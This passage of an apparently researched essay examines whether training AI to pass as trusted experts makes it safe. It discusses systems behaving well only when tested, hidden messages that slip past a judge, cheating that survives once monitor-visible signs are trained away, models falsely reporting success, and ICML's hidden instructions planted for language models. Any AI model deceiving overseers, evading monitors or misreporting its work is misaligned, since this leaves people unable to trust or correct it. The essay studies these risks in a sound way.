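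The scores did rise, to 22 and 27, when the researchers trained the models on 6,000 questions and answers of the same kind as the test. The models learned what their training data covered thoroughly. This fits the later success of judges on arithmetic, where every example uses the same skill. A set of grant abstracts repeats the form of the argument thousands of times but may include a particular fact about kidneys only once.

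Two things have changed since then. First, imitation has grown in scale. The 2023 copies learned from fewer than 100,000 conversations and answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to acquire Claude's capabilities. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models gained. But Anthropic also says that leading developers routinely make smaller versions of their own models by training them on the larger models' outputs, so these developers evidently expect the method to transfer more than tone.

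The other change is that models now often imitate a stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers, and a style of reasoning can itself be a skill. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning came to use logical connectives and human-sounding phrases much as R1 does. The researchers suspect that this way of reasoning is more effective. But models can still copy only the outward habits. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small models that imitated long reasoning by repeating themselves and reconsidering, without ever giving an answer.

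Grant abstracts offer no such reasoning to copy, so a generator trained on them has to find its own.

### How to test the science

To test whether a generator had learned to plan research, one would have to give reviewers a real and a generated proposal for the same title and ask which project they would fund, without mentioning machines. The reviewers would need to work in the relevant field, because someone with a doctorate in another area of biomedicine could notice an odd phrase but might miss that a stem-cell experiment could never distinguish between two explanations.

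Invented findings would distort even this comparison, because a project looks better with a promising result than without one. The generator should therefore receive real results, and reviewers should be able to look those results up and count unsupported claims separately from weaknesses in the plan. A simpler version would remove the preliminary findings from both abstracts and have reviewers compare the rest.

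The reviewers need testing too, as Li and colleagues' evaluators did. Researchers could take real abstracts and replace one aim in each with one that sounds right but can't test the hypothesis, keeping the style the same. If reviewers rate these as highly as the originals, their approval of generated abstracts means little. Researchers could also use the altered abstracts to test the judge during training. If it scored them as highly as the originals early on but lower later, that would be direct evidence that it had shifted from scoring surface features to scoring the quality of the argument.

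The final test of a research proposal is to run its experiments, which takes years. Researchers could instead use old proposals whose outcomes are known, but a language model may have read the papers that came out of them.

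## Whether passing for a trusted expert makes a system safe

Some AI safety researchers see imitation as a way to make a system trustworthy as well as skilled. Suppose a system imitates a person its developers trust, who would not sabotage the company's computers or try to seize power. If the system did either, it would be easy to distinguish from that person. So if nobody can tell the two apart, the system does neither.

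The formula for the ideal judge supports this argument up to a point. Suppose the trusted experts do something harmful once in a million attempts, and the generator does it once in a thousand. The judge gives the harmful act a reward of about 0.001, compared with 0.5 for ordinary work, so training makes the act less likely each time it occurs. But these harmful acts lower the generator's average reward by only about 0.00025, and a developer watching the score would not notice the drop. Training also does nothing to prevent the act if it never occurs during training.

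### Cohen and Hutter's defense

Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has defended the argument at length. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies it to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did, so an imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating humans very badly. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome needs a very careful argument, and they reply to six attempts to make one.

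David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that training a system to imitate people could produce a dangerous planner. People plan, so a good imitator of their decisions has to learn something like planning. But it might learn "achieve this goal" instead of "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first is often simpler. The best way to achieve almost any goal might involve taking control of everything first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data rule this out, because even very thorough human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like a plan that begins with world domination. Their reply is convincing for a learner that finds the best explanation of plentiful data, but less convincing for a network that has seen little data and has learned to plan only roughly as people do.

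Two more arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first is that a good predictor needs some part that decides what to think about, and that part might seek more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's decisions have only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world. The second is that an imitator that can reproduce human reasoning about means and ends contains a planner that might act against us. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out.

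Gwern Branwen suggested that a text imitator might come to treat its own output as a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. But a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author wouldn't either. The strangest argument is Paul Christiano's. A predictor might take seriously the idea that its data come from intelligent beings who are broadcasting human-like behavior so that they can later slip in a few well-timed "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter reply that the same explanation without the beings is simpler. (The sixth argument, about systems that behave well only in training, comes up below.)

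All of this concerns supervised learning. The two researchers think that reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are a real danger, and adversarial imitation trains its generator by reinforcement learning. The generator is much less worrying than an agent rewarded for results in the world, because its reward is meant for resembling people and covers only one text at a time. But it is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts, and the oyster abstracts showed how far that can be from what people write. The researchers' argument therefore applies to adversarial imitation only to the extent that the judge's score measures resemblance.

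Cohen is also much less confident about a common compromise, in which developers train a model for some other reward and use a KL penalty to keep it close to an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can fail in unfamiliar situations. An imitator that is unsure what the trusted person would do gives some probability to things the person would never do. The penalty for always doing one of these things can then be small compared with the reward, as it probably was for cheating on Countdown-Code. The researchers prefer an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain.

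### When copying is worse than trying

Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote several blog posts about imitation soon after Goodfellow and colleagues introduced their two-player game. In *Against mimicry*, he agrees that copying a person perfectly would be a simple and robust way to rule out most catastrophes. But he objects that people and machines have different abilities, so most machines can't copy a person exactly, and the closest copy they can manage may be useless.

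He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. An ideal judge would recognize a slow success as the robot's and give it no reward, but would give some reward for a collapse because it could have come from either.

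| How often the robot's pile collapses | Robot's average reward |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 5% of the time, like the person's | 0.025 |
| 50% of the time | 0.045 |
| Always | 0.048 |

The robot does best by failing every time, even though the person wants it to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Ye and colleagues' student did well by settling on the part of its teacher's range that it could reproduce, but the only part this robot can reproduce is the failures.

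A similar problem arises in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, where Christiano imagines training a system to play a video game. Human players sometimes collect a star, which the system can't learn to do. The judge learns that anyone who collects a star is human, so the system spends its training trying to collect stars. It scores very few points, although it might have matched the human score by playing in its own way. Christiano thinks the key problem with imitation is that copying how somebody does a task is often harder than doing the task.

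His remedy, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the expert to adapt too. The expert must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for the machine, while the machine tries to pass for the expert. In the first example, the person would take ten seconds to stack the blocks, and the robot would then be rewarded for stacking them slowly. In the second, the person would stop collecting stars, and the judge would have to find another difference.

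The machine can learn only what it and the person can both do in the same way. For example, a person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl can't teach each other anything about moving. Christiano hopes to get past this limit by having the machine imitate a person who works with AI assistants, which could eventually take it far beyond human ability, but he calls this an open question. The method also needs experts willing to study the judge and change how they work, but the NIH applicants whose abstracts Bou and colleagues used were not trying to be easy to imitate.

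Christiano thinks this arrangement makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely, because only the person is trying to achieve anything in the world. The machine is trained to pass for the person, and the judge is trained to tell them apart. The person is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so a judge that can recognize one will attribute it to the machine.

### What the judge fails to notice

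That last step requires a judge that can recognize a catastrophe in whatever it reads. The short article *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives one example where a judge works well and one where it doesn't. In the first, people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, so the judge can detect the failure by checking the grids. In the second, people supply photos of cat drawings and the imitator supplies similar photos with hidden messages, which the judge can't penalize if it can't find them.

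The article compares this with scoring the imitator by the probability it gives to what the person produced, as supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose that each photo could come in 1,024 equally likely versions that look the same, and that the imitator always picks the one that contains its message. A judge that can't see the difference gives it full reward. Under probability scoring, the imitator does very badly, because the person's photo is almost always one of the 1,023 versions to which it gave zero probability. But a probability score doesn't show whether the imitator can solve a Sudoku, and for some kinds of work the probability may be too hard to compute, as it is for models that reason before they answer.

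Experiments on real tasks suggest that the judge's limits are a serious problem. Damani and colleagues' judge could read every line of a software repair, but training on its score did not make the repairs more accurate. If a judge misses ordinary bugs, it would probably also miss bugs inserted on purpose.

### Good behavior under examination

The blog post *Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI* extends the argument for imitation to a world where everyone is replaced with an AI copy, one person at a time, starting with heads of government. If the world went differently after any replacement, people could use that difference to tell the copy from the person. Copies that nobody could ever tell from people would therefore lead to the same range of futures as the people would.

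A commenter, jimrandomh, objected that a test comes before the behavior that matters. A bank might test whether applicants for a teller's job are trustworthy, but a skilled con artist would pass and then rob the bank. Similarly, a capable system with other goals might imitate a person only while it thought someone was checking. The post's author replied that such a system would be distinguishable from a person, because it would eventually act differently.

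The definition is right, but developers can only test whether a system meets it. If 3,000 tests reveal no difference, the system could still misbehave in about one in a thousand similar situations, because a system with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If the system can recognize a test, passing every one shows little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

Cohen and Hutter offer two reasons to think that imitation training would not produce a system like the con artist. First, such a system would have to believe that training will end and that it will then be able to act in the world, and predicting people does not require this belief. Second, a hidden planner's only useful function during training would be to let the part that imitates people run. A component that always allowed this would work just as well, so training would tend to gradually remove the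 planner. They admit that the second argument is not decisive, because it depends on how the network is built.

The first reason seems weaker for language models. Their training data includes a lot of text about how companies train and test AI, so they can learn that training ends without having to infer it from experience. The second looks stronger, but it assumes the planner does nothing else of value. A generator that starts from a model already trained to pursue goals may use the same planning ability to do its work.

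Random checks would also help. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests occasionally pausing the system before it acts and having the person decide independently what to do. The judge then tries to tell the two decisions apart. Since the system can't predict which actions will be checked, it has an incentive to imitate the person every time. But if the checks cover a random 1% of actions, a single disastrous action has a 99% chance of going unchecked. A system that misbehaved 100 times would have about a 63% chance of being checked at least once, and the judge would still have to notice the problem.

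### People in unfamiliar positions

An imitator that is perfect in every situation is only as safe as the person would be in its place. No human has ever controlled all of humanity, but no one has ever been able to, so history is better evidence of people's abilities than of what they would do with that much power. The claim that few people would accept human extinction is stronger because it concerns what people want, but someone could abuse power in many ways without killing everyone.

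An AI system could easily end up in a position that no expert has been in. For example, a company might run thousands of copies of it at many times human speed, with access to all of the company's computers. The expert texts in its training data would contain no examples of what a trustworthy person does in that position.

Scale can also turn a tolerable human failing into a serious one. Suppose an expert acts dishonestly in one decision out of 10,000, which may be a handful of times in a career. A system that imitates the expert perfectly and makes ten million such decisions a day would act dishonestly about a thousand times a day. The judge won't correct this, because a perfect imitation includes the expert's faults.

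### Errors over long tasks

Long tasks can take an imitator into unfamiliar situations even when it starts in a familiar one. Suppose a system takes 100 steps and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each. If it always recovers immediately, it makes 0.1 bad steps per task on average. But if its first mistake leads to a situation the experts never faced, and every later step is bad too, the average is about 5. In the second case, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of bad steps.

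Adversarial training has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning because it trains the generator on its own outputs. These include the situations that the generator's mistakes lead to, so the judge can reward it for recovering. But this works only for tasks no longer than those in training. For example, training a generator only to write abstracts doesn't train it to run a month-long research project.

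Cole Wyeth (2025) accepts this difficulty but still thinks imitation is the best option. He argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that any system that shares a person's values needs a detailed model of that person. An imitator needs only the model, because running it produces the person's behavior, values included, while other systems must also be made to care about the values the model describes. Wyeth says the imitation must stay faithful in new circumstances and over long periods, which he calls "nontrivial". If it did, developers could run an imitation of a trusted researcher at high speed. The argument makes sense for a faithful simulation of a person, but it offers little support for training on finished texts, which record only a small part of what their writers know and care about.

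### Expert-like alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and many AI companies hope that AI will do much of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates empirical alignment research, which people can check through experiments, from conceptual research, which they mostly check by thinking about it. He is more optimistic about automating empirical research, and hopes that doing so can then help with conceptual research.

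The results so far concern problems where success can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends this kind of work to ten common failures, but according to its discussion, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Developers don't need a model to imitate experts when they can score its results. Imitation would be most useful for conceptual work, where a judge is also least able to check the result.

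*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) defends a plan for such work against the criticism that AI trained by people who don't know how to solve the problem would only repeat their bad ideas. Clymer proposes grading AI agents on how they investigate a question instead of on whether the grader agrees with their answer. Graders would assess how well the agents respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. To limit bias, the questions would be ones that graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment. Developers could then put hard questions to a group of agents trained in slightly different ways.

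Clymer bases his minimum standard on imitation. Developers could train agents to predict what the most reasonable people from many political backgrounds would do, then let the agents research and debate for a long time. He argues that if the imitations were faithful, trusting them would be at least as good as trusting the people. He also suggests testing the agents by withholding everything written after 2020 and seeing how many later discoveries they make. All of this requires agents that are not badly misaligned at the start and do not become so as their work gets harder.

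One commenter on the post argued that Clymer had misunderstood the critics' complaint about "slop", by which they meant subtly bad work that is hard to tell from good work, not bad work in general. The commenter found language models hard to use for mathematics and unusual algorithms because finding the models' mistakes took longer than doing the work alone. Clymer answered that his agents would also learn to look for subtle mistakes, at least the ones that people can identify.

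Another critic, Jeremy Gillen, argued that grading the investigation leaves the same problem, because an agent can learn to look as if it is weighing evidence carefully, and it takes expertise to tell whether it is. Gillen also thought that Clymer treated agents as either basically well-meaning or secretly scheming, when most would have confused or unstable goals that fit neither description. Clymer said that people are like this too, and that human institutions have often improved anyway. Gillen replied that most groups of people asked to solve alignment would at some point decide to do something else.

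The objection about subtle errors is the stronger of the two for a system trained to pass as an expert. Training against a judge removes the errors the judge can detect and leaves the others. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and the judge can detect eight. After training, similar drafts might contain only the other two. The work is better, but if human reviewers miss the same errors as the judge, they will find nothing wrong, and their approval will no longer show that the work is sound.

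In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this as one of several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. They set aside deliberate sabotage and point out that current models already oversell their work. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

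Imitation could help with another of their reasons, that AI makes mistakes no person would. For example, an AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A judge could learn to treat such mistakes as signs of machine work, and the generator would stop making them. The remaining mistakes would be more like the ones human reviewers already know to look for.

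But imitating experts would not make many copies of one system as independent as many people. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that all suggest a new model is safe. Suppose each paper alone would double the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten that rely on the same doubtful assumption may do little more than double them. Clymer's group of advisers has the same weakness if the agents come from the same starting model and learn from the same graders.

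How much this matters depends on what developers use the research for. In the discussion of Clymer's post, one commenter guessed that AI able to do week-long machine learning tasks, even without interesting ideas of its own, could speed up safety work five to ten times. Another replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do 90% of the work for a tenfold speed-up, and people would still need time to understand the results and find mistakes. People who check results this way can discard bad ones. But under Clymer's plan, developers would also ask the agents whether to release a new model, and a convincing wrong answer could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the error.

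## What overseers lose when machine-like signs disappear

Overseers who can't check everything have to decide what to check first, and text that sounds machine-written is an easy place to start. They use machine-like signs either to establish who wrote something or as a quick warning that the work may be poor or the system may be misbehaving.

Two machine learning conferences have policed the use of language models differently. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because an author of each had promised to review other submissions without a language model and then used one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced the rejections in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* and said they were judging only who or what wrote the reviews, not their quality. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used detectors to flag suspicious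 papers for its area chairs. It said it would act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference or a false claim.

If a generator learns to pass for an expert, a conference like ICML can no longer enforce its rule by reading the text. A conference like ICLR is worse off only if the generator still invents references, because its area chairs can no longer treat assistant-like prose as a warning of them.

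### A thousand essays

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the human essays, or nine. If it catches 90% of the machine-written essays, it flags 99 essays, 90 of them correctly. If it catches only 20%, it flags 29 essays, 20 of them correctly. Nicks and colleagues saw the detection rate fall by about this much when they trained a story-writing model against a commercial detector.

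The share of essays that are machine-written also matters, but nobody knows it. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, led a survey of more than 95,000 American students in spring 2024. About two thirds used AI, and at least 9% of those admitted cheating with it, or roughly 6% of all students. Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey already felt like something "from a past life". In a later survey of more than 6,000 students in Britain, 67% of AI users said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Almost a third of the students did not use AI, so about 22% of all students used it and did not say they would avoid it when told to. The 6% and 22% are shares of students, not essays, but they give a plausible range.

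| Share of essays that are machine-written | Detector catches | Flags that are right | Unflagged essays that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 90% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 6% | 20% | 56% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 1% |
| 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| 22% | 90% | 96% | 3% |
| 22% | 20% | 85% | 19% |

When the detector gets worse at catching machine-written essays, it still wrongly flags about nine honest students, but they make up a much larger share of the students flagged. If 10% of essays are machine-written, a flagged student's chance of being innocent rises from 9% to 31%.

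An editor who uses the same detector to choose which papers to check will find fewer faults when the detector gets worse. Suppose that 30% of machine-written papers contain an invented reference, compared with 3% of human ones. Among 1,000 papers, 100 of them machine-written, 57 have the fault, and the editor has time to check 99. With the better detector, the editor checks the 99 flagged papers and finds the fault in 27. With the worse one, the editor checks the 29 flagged papers and 70 others at random, and finds it in only 10. There are still 57 faulty papers, but an editor who counted only the faults found would think that authors had become more careful.

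### Accusing students

Undark (2025) reported that Turnitin, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI writing, licenses its products to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students. Some of its customers have stopped using its AI detector. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, cites research finding that such tools are unreliable and biased against students whose first language is not English.

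Washington State University followed in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors, Davis (2026) reports that the university ran 148,547 pieces of student work through the detector in one semester. Turnitin puts its false-alarm rate at 1% to 2%, so Davis estimates that at least 1,485 of these were falsely flagged. That rate applies only to human-written work, so if machines wrote a tenth of the submissions, the figure at 1% would be about 1,340. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was the detector's result. The boards would not decide on a score alone, so these findings don't show that the students were innocent.

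Newer detectors may make far fewer mistakes. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, cites a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 from Pangram's own audits. At that rate, the same semester's work would have produced about 15 false flags. A student who writes 30 essays over a degree has a 26% chance of at least one false flag at a 1% rate, and a 0.3% chance at 1 in 10,000, assuming that errors are independent.

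A detector's errors on one student's essays may well not be independent, because the student keeps the same writing habits. The best-known evidence of this kind is a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) uses the test to argue for caution. Those detectors are now obsolete, so the figure is a poor guide to current products, but a low average error rate can still hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of the essays by one student in twenty and 0.5% of everyone else's. Its overall rate is still about 1%, but about half of its false accusations fall on that small group.

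A wrong accusation of AI use is also hard to answer. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a plagiarism case rests on a dated source, which anyone can compare with the essay. An AI detector produces only a number, so there is no source to check the essay against.

One such case reached a New York court. According to the law firm LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026), Turnitin's AI detector gave a score of 100% to an essay by a first-year student at Adelphi University. The student was in a program for students with autism and had received tutoring on the essay. He or she submitted results from two other detectors that classified it as human, but the university did not seriously address them, and the official who had made the original decision also rejected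 the appeal. The court annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record. It ruled on whether the university had a rational basis for its finding and followed its own rules, so the case doesn't establish who wrote the essay. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* contrasts it with a Minnesota case about a doctoral exam, in which the accusation did not rest on a detector and the court sided with the university.

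Giving up detectors also has drawbacks. A post on a Washington State faculty forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complains that the university withdrew Turnitin's AI detector mid-semester without warning. The post describes substantial unauthorized AI use, especially in online courses and writing-heavy programs, where instructors have few other ways to notice it.

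Universities also disagree about what they are trying to detect. Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, reports that academics have no consensus on where acceptable help from AI ends and dishonesty begins, and that fear of bias discourages many from disclosing their own use. Disclosure is probably the most accurate sign of machine involvement, and an institution that punishes people on weak evidence may lose it.

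### Hidden phrases in peer review

ICML checked for reviews written by language models without relying on style. Its organizers hid an instruction in the file of every submitted paper, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen. A person also checked every flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, a far better guarantee than any detector offers on a single text.

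This kind of evidence would still work if a model wrote exactly like an expert, because it relies on a sign the conference planted rather than on the model's style. It does require the model to follow the hidden instruction, which most models did more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline.

The method mostly detects reviewers who paste in a model's output unchanged, and it caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1% includes reviews by people who were allowed some help from a model, and only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered the survey. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most violations went unnoticed, perhaps because they involved lighter help than writing the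 whole review.

The conference also assigned some reviewers at random to the ban or to a rule that allowed limited use of language models. The rule made almost no difference to papers' scores or final decisions, though reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when reviewers were allowed to use a model. The models' help may have been harmless, or the two groups may have behaved similarly because many people in both broke their rule.

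Other conferences have relied on Pangram. The company's own analysis found that 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. Pangram also ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and reports that it never confused fully human with fully machine-written reviews. At NeurIPS, 273 of 969 submissions (28%) to a track for position papers got the maximum Pangram score of 100%. The detector divides a paper into windows and flags each one it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A score of 100% means that it flagged every window, and NeurIPS warned that this does not mean a model wrote every word. According to Hullman, the track rejected 18% of its submissions without review, so it evidently did not treat the maximum score alone as sufficient grounds for rejection.

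Any of this protects the quality of reviewing only if machine-written reviews are worse, and increasingly they are not. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews written by well-paid experts and considered unusually good by editors and authors. The AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at one medical journal, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

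A warning that a paper is machine-written can therefore stop helping editors find mistakes, even if the detector is perfect. In the example of the 1,000 papers, suppose that 3% of the machine-written papers contained invented references, the same rate as human-written ones. An editor who checked the 99 flagged papers would then find about three with invented references, about as many as in 99 papers chosen at random. Machine authorship may still matter for other reasons, such as confidentiality or an author's consent.

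### What readers notice

Most people are poor at recognizing machine text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 German university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. If those lecturers graded the 1,000 essays and acted on every suspicion, they would catch 57 of the machine-written essays and wrongly accuse 324 students, so 15% of their accusations would be right.

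The closest evidence for content platforms comes from ordinary readers, not moderators. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse a book of being machine-written, but leaves open whether the reviewers can recognize machine writing. Earlier experiments give reason to doubt it, since about 4,600 people judging short self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers of news excerpts rated human and machine text almost identically, and text from a model with 7 billion parameters was as convincing as text from GPT-4o. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 excerpts, but after about 30 it fell and they increasingly called everything fake. A moderator who reads hundreds of posts in a shift would reach that point early.

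People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to separate magazine and newspaper articles from machine-written articles with the same titles. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones. This was little better than guessing, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who used models regularly flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones.

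Russell and colleagues then gave those five readers four more sets of articles, 300 in all. The articles in the hardest set came from OpenAI's o1-pro, a kind of model new to the readers, which had instructions to sound human.

| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Caught in the hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 87% |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 0% |
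| 4 | 97% | 6% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 93% |
| Majority of the five | 99% | 0% | 100% |

The five readers' majority vote was wrong about one article in 300, which matched the best commercial detector. Individual readers were much less dependable. Reader 3 did well until the o1-pro articles, then missed nearly all of them because their informal touches seemed human. Reader 1 wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the hardest set. A school that hired one reader would not know whether that reader was prone to missing AI text or to accusing human writers. Even at the average rates from the first set, only 72% of accusations among the 1,000 essays would be correct. A panel of five is safer but would cost $10,000 for those essays at the study's rate of $2 per reader per article. The panel made no false accusations across 150 human articles, but that is consistent with a true rate of up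 to 2%.

Russell and colleagues' panel relied most on stock vocabulary and formulaic structure. They could still find these signs after paraphrasing, but probably couldn't if the model had been trained against a judge that keeps learning. The biomedical readers who did no better than chance on abstracts from Bou and colleagues' trained generator were chosen for their knowledge of the field, which is a different skill from detecting machine text. It would be useful to know how Russell and colleagues' panel would do on the same abstracts.

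### Checking something other than style

Checking the claims is one alternative, which ICLR's rule already implies. An invented reference is a fault whether a person or a model wrote it, and an editor can look it up in a few minutes. Other claims take far longer to check, and some, such as a preliminary finding in a grant abstract, can't be confirmed without seeing the laboratory's records.

Language models can do some of the checking, if people know how well they do it. Clanuwat (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, argues that developers have judged AI reviewing tools too much by how closely their reviews resemble human ones and too little by the errors they find. Her benchmark inserts logical contradictions into conference papers and counts how many a tool detects. Each test has a clear right answer, though an inserted contradiction may be easier to find than an honest mistake in a study's design.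 The tools also remained vulnerable to manipulation, so an editor could not leave the decision to them.

Teachers can ask for drafts and other records of how a student did the work, as Goldbach recommends. These records don't depend on how the final text sounds, but someone has to keep and read them, and students can fake them. Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It*, describes a student who answered an accusation by sharing a ChatGPT conversation that began with the student's supposed first draft. Pangram classified the draft as entirely machine-written, and according to the log, the conversation had started after Kumar made the accusation. Records are better evidence when the institution collects them as students work, but this also means monitoring every honest student.

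Questioning students about their essays tests whether they understand them, which matters more to a teacher than who wrote them. But at 15 minutes each, interviews about 1,000 essays would take 250 hours. Interviewing only the flagged students takes 25 hours with the detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays. With the one that catches 20%, it takes about 7 hours but misses 80 of the 100 machine-written essays. Making an essay sound more human doesn't help a student avoid a random interview, but interviewing one student in ten would reach only about ten of the 100 who submitted machine-written essays.

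Exams avoid the problem of identifying authors if someone actually supervises them. A student told Kumar that many people consulted ChatGPT on their phones during an in-class assessment in a large lecture hall. Chirikov objects that a short exam tests a narrow group of skills, while much of what universities teach requires working on something for weeks. The Washington State memo recommends the University of Sydney's compromise of separating secure assessments from those where students may use AI. Goldbach cites November 2026 research by England's higher education regulator and the organization Advance HE that found that a significant proportion of assessments are unsupervised and that students can complete many of them to a high standard with little effort of their own.

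*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* supports pooling several texts by the same person, but this takes time because a teacher has to wait for enough essays. It also works less well when people use a model only sometimes, which seems to be common. Of the 506 reviewers whom ICML caught through hidden phrases, only 51 were found to have used a model in more than half of their reviews.

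### When the warning becomes a training target

AI developers also watch for odd behavior, such as unexplained changes to files or reports of success that don't match the results. Unlike a teacher, a developer decides what the model trains on, so they can accidentally train it to stop showing these warning signs.

Suppose a model cheats on 2% of its tasks. A monitor looks for a sign that appears in half of the tasks where the model cheats and in 1% of the honest ones. The monitor raises an alarm in about 2% of all tasks, and about half of the alarms are right. The developer then trains the model to avoid alarms. This training could have either of two results.

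| | Tasks with cheating | Cheating that shows the sign | Tasks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| The model cheats less | 0.2% | 50% | 1.1% |
| The model cheats as before, without the sign | 2% | 1% | 1.0% |

The model cheats ten times as often in the last row as in the one above it, but the alarm rates are nearly the same. To tell 1.1% from 1.0%, the developer would need tens of thousands of tasks and a very precise estimate of the false alarm rate. A fall in alarms after such training is therefore poor evidence that the model has improved. The reasoning that models write before they answer is also less informative to a monitor if developers have trained the model on how that reasoning looks.

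Training against a sign can still remove the fault, as it did when Damani and colleagues' judge could see altered test files. A sign that is part of the fault, like the altered file, can't disappear while the fault remains. But training can remove a sign that only tends to accompany the fault, like a strange tone in the model's report, and leave the fault in place.

Developers can keep some of their checks out of training to have independent evidence afterward, but the model then misses anything it might have learned from them. Keeping a check out is also hard. If a model fails the check and the developer retrains it until it passes, the check has become a training target, though a slower one. Choosing among finished models has a similar effect. If a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, and a developer tries ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about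 40%.

A check held back from training also has to be of a different kind from those used in it. Otherwise, a model that learns to fool the training checks may fool the held-back one too, as happened with similar detectors in experiments by Nicks and colleagues.

Finally, developers can test whether the warning sign still works. They can collect tasks where direct evidence shows that the trained model cheated, and measure how often the sign appears. If it used to appear in half of such tasks and now appears in one in a hundred, its absence elsewhere is no longer good evidence that the model is honest.
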